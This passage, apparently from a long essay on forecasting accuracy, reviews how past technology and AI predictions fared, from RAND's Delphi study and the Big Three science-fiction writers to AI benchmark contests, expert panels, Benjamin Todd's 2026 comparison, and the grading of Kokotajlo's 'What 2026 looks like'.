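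Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this holds only for predicted events that happened. In the 423 forecasts her team analysed statistically, 152 events happened within the allowed time and 84 outside it. The team had no date for the other 187, so they don't affect the average error. Some of these were forecasts that a situation would stay the same, which can't come true late. But many others must be events that had still not happened by 2018, and those forecasts were too optimistic about timing, if not wrong altogether. If someone predicts ten inventions for 2000, and one arrives in 1995, one in 2005 and the other eight never, the average error calculated this way is zero.

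### What became of Delphi forecasts

Most of the expert opinion in Mullins's study came from one source, RAND's 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. It was an early large use of the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The team counted 11 successes among 61 forecasts, or 18%. (The table in the study prints 16.4%, which would be 10 out of 61.)

Some of the difficulty comes from the report's wording. The panel predicted that by 1984 the military would use a lightweight rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, but American soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. It also predicted that "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases would be available in 2000, though doctors had long been vaccinating people against particular diseases. The panel may have meant a single vaccine against many diseases. Mullins's researchers assumed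 they were misreading such forecasts, since experts would hardly have predicted something that already existed.

The RAND panel was also too cautious about some inventions. Nineteen forecasts from expert opinion, nearly all of them RAND's, came true, on average six years earlier than predicted. Most of the other predicted events had not happened at all. The panel therefore had trouble telling which technologies would come quickly and which would not come, and moving all its dates earlier or later wouldn't have fixed that.

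A smaller Delphi study did better. In 1981 researchers collected 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine that experts expected to happen within thirty years and nine that they didn't. According to Kott and Perconti, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) turned out right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time. But it is often easy to predict that something will not happen, and 72% would be less impressive if most of the correct predictions were about things that didn't happen. Neither study shows whether the Delphi procedure makes forecasts better or worse, because nobody gave the same questions to similar experts who answered without it.

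### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

The sharpest disagreement about the record concerns individual futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make the twenty-first century the most important in history. People often objected that humans have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky responds in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with the records of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction and they became famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions.

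Arb Research, a consultancy, did the grading in about eight weeks. It gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions using software and by hand. It left out fiction, as well as predictions that had nothing to do with technology. Contractors helped to grade the rest, and Arb offered $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that it changed after a reader's correction. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

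| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the ambiguous ones count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up the results for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to read documents and passages from books. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky thinks Heinlein's record is bad, and some of Heinlein's hits were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would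 not happen. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

Arb also scored how difficult each prediction was, which should help to separate foresight from safe guesses. On the most difficult ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. But the graders knew the outcomes, and the highest level of difficulty was described as "prescient, no trend to go off". A failed prediction is awkward to call prescient, so these results may overstate how well Asimov and Clarke did. It would have been better to have people who didn't know the outcomes score the difficulty, or at least to describe the top level without a word that implies success.

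Luu's verdict on a different group, the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list, was much harsher. He judged 4 of Kurzweil's 59 predictions correct (7%), compared with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to grade. The programmer Steve Yegge, one of the people Luu added from memory, scored 50%, which Yegge himself thought was too generous.

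Luu grades predictions as written and counts one as correct only if every part is true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use. Luu marks this wrong because only neural networks were. He also declines to grade statements that something "may well" happen, since nothing could prove them false. This is reasonable when calculating a hit rate, but forecasters who were properly cautious get no credit for it. Luu then criticises the remaining forecasters for overconfidence, although his grading rule had already excluded those who sounded less sure.

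Luu objects that Arb was lenient. It marked as right a passage in which Asimov only asks questions about computers in professional sport, such as whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable. It also accepted predictions that an existing trend would become somewhat stronger. Finally, Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the calculation instead of counting them as misses.

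### How much is the sample and how much the standard

The near misses explain little of the difference. If every ambiguous prediction and near miss counts as wrong, the three writers' combined hit rate falls from 44% to 37%, still far above the 3–10% Luu found for his futurists. Luu accepts that the writers would score significantly higher after this correction. He would also reject some of the 171 predictions that Arb marked as right, but he would have to reject about 125 of them to bring the rate down to 10%, and he discusses only a few.

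Kurzweil allows a better test of the standard, because Karnofsky and Luu both discuss him. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong published a second assessment, in which volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Their ratings give very different results depending on how one adds them up:

- Roughly a quarter of the ratings that took a side were "true" or "weakly true". Karnofsky uses this comparison, and calls Kurzweil's overall record something between "mediocre" and "fine".
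- 12% of all the ratings were "true".
- For 14 of the 105 predictions (13%), "true" was the most common rating, according to a reader who reanalysed the data after Luu's post.
- For 3 of the 105 (3%), the average rating was closest to "true". Luu prefers this count.

All four figures come from the same predictions and the same volunteers, so the sample can't explain the differences. Luu is right that adding up all the ratings can mislead, because volunteers could skip predictions, and the ones they skipped may have been harder to judge. But his count is very strict. If 24 of 32 volunteers rate a prediction "true" and the other eight can't decide, the average falls halfway between "true" and "weakly true", and the prediction just misses counting as "true".

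The choice of grading standard alone can change Kurzweil's score from about 25% to 3%. Results also depend on which predictions are sampled. Even on the lenient count, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those of the three science-fiction writers, although his looked only 20 years ahead. Kurzweil also made bolder predictions than most people, such as that by about 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu replies that boldness doesn't excuse Kurzweil's record, because the predictions he got right were mostly safe ones. For example, he predicted that cochlear implants, which help deaf people to hear, would be in wide use, and their use had kept growing at a steady rate.

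Nobody has yet had the same judges grade both groups by the same rule. Two or three people could do this fairly quickly by grading 50 random predictions from each group, once as written and once with credit for near misses, without knowing who made them. Their grades would separate the effect of the sample (the difference between the groups under one rule) from the effect of the standard (the difference between the rules within one group).

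Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what these past predictions imply for forecasts made today. Karnofsky thinks that if science-fiction writers could get nearly half of their casual predictions right, AI forecasts based on thousands of hours of research should be taken seriously. He adds that past forecasters, such as Kahn and Wiener, could be overconfident and still useful. Luu answers that probabilities and long reports don't help if the most important number in them is a guess. Both points seem fair, since a 40% hit rate on difficult questions is a good reason to listen to a forecast but not to plan as if it were certain.

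### Subject, method and horizon

Both studies that compared forecasts about information technology with forecasts about other technologies found the former more accurate. Albright found accuracy of about 80% for information technology and 50% or less for other technologies. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy of 0.87 for sensing, command and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from a period when computing improved unusually steadily. The record in other fields is more mixed. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) reviews five decades of American forecasts and finds that some technologies, such as the integrated factory systems of the 1980s, fell short of expectations, while others far exceeded them.

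Predicting what a machine will be able to do also seems easier than predicting what people will do with it. In Arb's data, 51% of the predictions purely about technology were right, compared with 35% of those about its effects on the economy or culture. All three writers show the same pattern. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but concluded that households would have many of them. In Mullins's study, forecasts about the economy were the least successful (18%) and those about population the most (41%). Population is easier to predict because most people who will be adults in the next twenty years have already been born.

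Both studies that compared forecasts systematically found that quantitative methods did better than opinion. In Mullins's study, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49% of the time, against 17% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's report, and the trend forecasts came from only three documents. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 in a United Nations report on agriculture. The difference between the methods may therefore have more to do with these few documents than with the methods themselves. Extending a trend can also fail badly when the forecaster doesn't know what drives it. Luu points out that around 2000, when futurists were predicting ever faster growth in computing speed, undergraduate courses already taught why such growth would be hard to sustain.

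The effect of the forecast horizon is the least clear. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts of ten years (34%), 11–20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). Both results can be right, since Mullins did not look at short forecasts. Her rule also allows longer forecasts larger errors, three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one, so similar success rates mean that the longer forecasts were less precise. Kott and Perconti found a high score at 20–30 years, but they graded no shorter forecasts by the same standard, so their result does not show that longer forecasts are as accurate as shorter ones.

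These hit rates also leave out events that nobody predicted. Scientific American notes that even Asimov did not foresee the internet in his forecasts for 2014, but no grader could mark that as a miss because he made no prediction about it. Kott and Perconti think such omissions are as serious as false predictions, since an army can be surprised by a weapon that nobody expected. To measure omissions, a researcher would have to list the most important technologies of 2000 and check how many appear in the forecasts of 1967.

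## How surveys and tournaments about AI turned out

Kahn and Wiener's graders had to guess what many of the innovations meant and how confident the two men had been. Organisers of group forecasts about AI since 2021 have mostly avoided these problems. They put the same questions to everyone, asked for numbers or probabilities, and chose deadlines close enough that many have now passed. Many questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI models. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to grade, although it can be hard to say what the scores mean outside the test.

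### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history.

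The median forecast for MATH was 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, nearly the level forecast for 2025. The median forecast for MMLU was 57.1% by June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks, which covered video and images. They expected a score of 73.0% on recognising actions in short videos, and the result was 75.3%. They expected 70.4% on recognising pictures that someone had altered slightly to fool the model, and the result was 66.6%. Their large errors were therefore limited to language models.

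Timing also accounts for part of the MATH error. Google announced Minerva just before the deadline. If it had waited a week, the official result would probably have been much lower and the forecasts would have looked far more accurate, although the technology would have been the same.

An earlier review of 64 AI questions, from July 2021, had found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite, that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions this review in its analysis of a Metaculus tournament with 111 other AI questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023.

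### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament about threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding track record on short-range forecasting questions. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and give persuasive reasons.

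By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
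| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances participants gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts gave 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. The worst possible score is 1.

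Anyone who gives many events a 2% chance should expect one of them to happen now and then. Four surprises in the same direction look worse, but these weren't independent mistakes, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. A person who misjudged that would have been wrong on all four.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about green technology, overestimating its progress. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

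The experts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better results on AI might owe as much to enthusiasm for their own subject as to knowledge of it. The tournament results don't show how much each contributed.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to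 the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament doesn't yet help anyone decide whose long-range views on AI to trust. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

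### The survey on 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Because the respondents were volunteers with unusual views, their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers thought, though they are a good test of whether enthusiasts exaggerate.

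| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
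| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck, because early predictions that were too low offset later ones that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their predictions after that announcement. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

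Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some of those who explained their answers ignored the existing trend and said only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at these tasks might look dangerous. This was reasonable to consider, since the question counted only published scores, but it turned out to be wrong.

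The companies' annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By December, the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the questionnaire's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, so an up-to-date starting figure would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extended a trend of doubling or tripling every year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

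Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for a higher rating on cybersecurity, 65% on models acting autonomously, and 30% on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, went unresolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. A fallback in the resolution criteria might have allowed it to be resolved.

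Just over a third of respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges contained it, but the share varied widely, from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. Answers to the same question tend to be wrong together, so 900 ranges about seven questions are much weaker evidence of good calibration than 900 ranges that were each about a different question.

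People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. This doesn't mean the two groups are equally likely to be right about the date because, as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of progress towards replacing workers.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

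The tournament and the survey on 2025 provide little evidence about how opinions change. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer new questions roughly every month for three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the panel may also show which experts respond best to new evidence.

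*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute added 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it weights the public's answers to match the US population. Many of these members of the public had been especially keen participants in earlier research, and weighting by characteristics such as age can't fully correct for that.

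The panel's early forecasts of coding ability quickly went out of date. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so AI reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

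The test had only 15 problems, though, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of them. According to a comment on the institute's post, four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it appears from the scores.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a stated probability of success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the public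 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year.

The same wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

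| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These shifts are modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% raised their answer by more than that, and 11% lowered it by more. Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts did, and now nearly match them.

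On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than about nine in ten of their peers. It must do this on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

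The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it is earlier than the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The experts' 75% date was 2065. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with the same spread of dates, would pass 50% overall in about 2057. The date also doesn't show whether experts have moved their AGI forecasts earlier, because the institute repeated the question about AI's importance, not the one about AGI.

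Letting a panel judge the outcome is practical when an event is hard to define, but its answers are easy to misreport. In an early wave, panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because a panelist who is certain that exactly a quarter of the others will call progress rapid should answer 25%, and so should one who thinks there is a 25% chance that all of them will. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected its report after critics objected.

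The panel has also predicted when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems would probably rank above superforecasters on one type of question. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that headlines about the test go beyond the evidence. It reports that superforecasters led the overall ranking and were almost 50% more accurate on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it is right that the result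 depends on the type of question.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest known gap between what a group expected and what happened is in mathematics. AI Impacts, which revised the dataset of AI predictions described earlier, has also surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It reports the 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

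These surveys are best known for the year by which respondents give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so neither forecast can be graded yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Only the 2023 answer fits that habit, since it was 24 years away and the 2016 answer was 45 years away.

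*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also includes shorter-term forecasts. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and to write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician.

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

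The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037, some 17 years earlier than in the AI Impacts survey. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it, but the respondents also differed.

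In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. About a week later, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reported a declaration by Fields medallists alarmed at what the technology industry was doing to their subject. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, so it had now solved two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the year's results, along with the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane.

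The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median forecast of about thirty years, but it took 21 months. The median doesn't show how much chance they gave to an early date, so they may not have ruled one out. The panel's 10% by 2027 is also not absurd on its own, because one in ten events given that chance should happen. But AI solved more than one of these problems, over a year before the deadline, and Todd notes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasters who thought such abilities were merely unlikely to arrive so soon would have expected fewer results, even in a year of fast progress.

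### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published a comparison of AI forecasts on 24 October 2026. He looked back over about 18 months and ranked several groups by how far their expectations were from what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and by his reckoning only slightly.

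Todd also checked his own predictions. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. Of the rough figures he gave then for the end of 2026, he thinks about three were on track and three or four too low. He joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that August and made formal forecasts, though he admits that he rushed them. His comparison includes these results:

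| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
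| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Both of his benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was even further from the actual results. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances unusually fast, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

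Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. A score that goes from 2% to 4% in one period and keeps doubling will reach 16% after two more, but adding two points each time gives only 8%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

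Expectations about the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd had agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has not. This forecast deserves some credit, because plenty of people were predicting mass unemployment. But the simplest baseline, "no change", would have given the same answer, so the forecast took less foresight than an accurate one about FrontierMath would have. In the survey on 2025, some respondents expected a surge of public concern about technology because they thought AI would disrupt the job market, and neither happened.

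Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The results on benchmarks and employment fit this view well. Revenue fits less well, because customers were paying for AI at a rate that surprised even enthusiasts. Companies may spend heavily on AI before they learn to use it well, in which case any effect on employment would come later.

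Todd's ranking depends heavily on which questions he compared. Most of the questions in the table concern benchmarks or revenue, where growth has been unusually fast. The panel had to ask about things that someone can measure every few months, which favours tests of software and mathematics over, say, robots in hospitals. With different questions, superforecasters might have been closer to the experts, as they were over the 38 questions of the Persuasion Tournament. Timing matters too, because in October a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low but not yet too high.

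The favourable verdict on company leaders also depends on a generous standard. Todd's rule of thumb is that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Under the 30% rule that Mullins used for long-range forecasts, a six-month prediction fails if the event takes more than about eight months. Leaders also chose what to predict and when to speak, while superforecasters had to answer the institute's questions. Still, taking up to three times as long as predicted is a smaller error than some others here. For example, AI got close to Todd's 2030 figure for FrontierMath in about a fifth of the time he had allowed.

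His own median forecast for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. In October he thought this was the one question on which he might have been too optimistic.

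## How named people's AI predictions turned out

People who make predictions in speeches, essays and interviews choose their own subject, wording and deadline, so their records are harder to compare than those of people who answer set questions in a survey or tournament. It helps to treat every prediction the same way, by quoting the exact words, judging them at the deadline the speaker set, and noting separately when the event happened, if it did. A prediction that came true a year late is still a miss, but readers can then tell it apart from one that has never come true.

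### Early predictions about human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither had happened by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but a grader who thinks that result too minor might not count the prediction as fulfilled until the results of 2026.

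In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. "A generation" is not an exact deadline, but the prediction was wrong even if it means forty years. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so a careful collector would record the reporter's name next to his.

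Some people at the time expected less of AI. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. An archive of only failed predictions would leave out correct ones like his.

For each of the 95 predictions in their study, Armstrong and Sotala calculated how many years away the predictor expected human-level AI to be. More than a third of the predictions fell between 15 and 25 years, a range that includes Simon's twenty. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own expected death, and found little support for it.

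Many predictions put AI about twenty years away, which is a reason for suspicion, because people speaking decades apart can't all be right about that. But it doesn't show that the latest prediction is wrong. If one person said "twenty years" in 1970, another in 1990 and a third in 2010, the first two were wrong, but the third could still be right if AI arrives by 2030.

### How to grade a story

Many recent predictions of human-level AI are not due yet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's weaknesses. A detailed story about the years in between can be checked sooner. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story of how AI might develop over the next five years. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 assuming that account was true,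 and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

As with Claude's story about California, graders should judge each claim separately. They can proceed like this:

1. Copy out every checkable claim with its year, before looking up what happened.
2. Group claims that repeat one idea, so that five sentences about propaganda don't count five times.
3. Give each claim a verdict for its own year. If the event came in a different year, note the gap.
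4. Grade other stories from the same time in the same way, as a baseline.

An outside reader did some of this for *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

In total, 19 of the 35 claims were right (54%), and accuracy fell as the story went on. The reader graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' forecaster needed, the grading would have taken more than seven hours. The reader also changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who was about to publish another scenario with Kokotajlo. A language model found two predictions that the reader had missed, but it also merged separate claims and gave one claim a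 2030 deadline that Kokotajlo had not set.

### "What 2026 looks like", year by year

For 2022, Kokotajlo expected companies to turn their language models into chatbots that people would find fun but erratic. He also expected programmers to start building "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model split up a task and check each other's work. People now call these agent frameworks.

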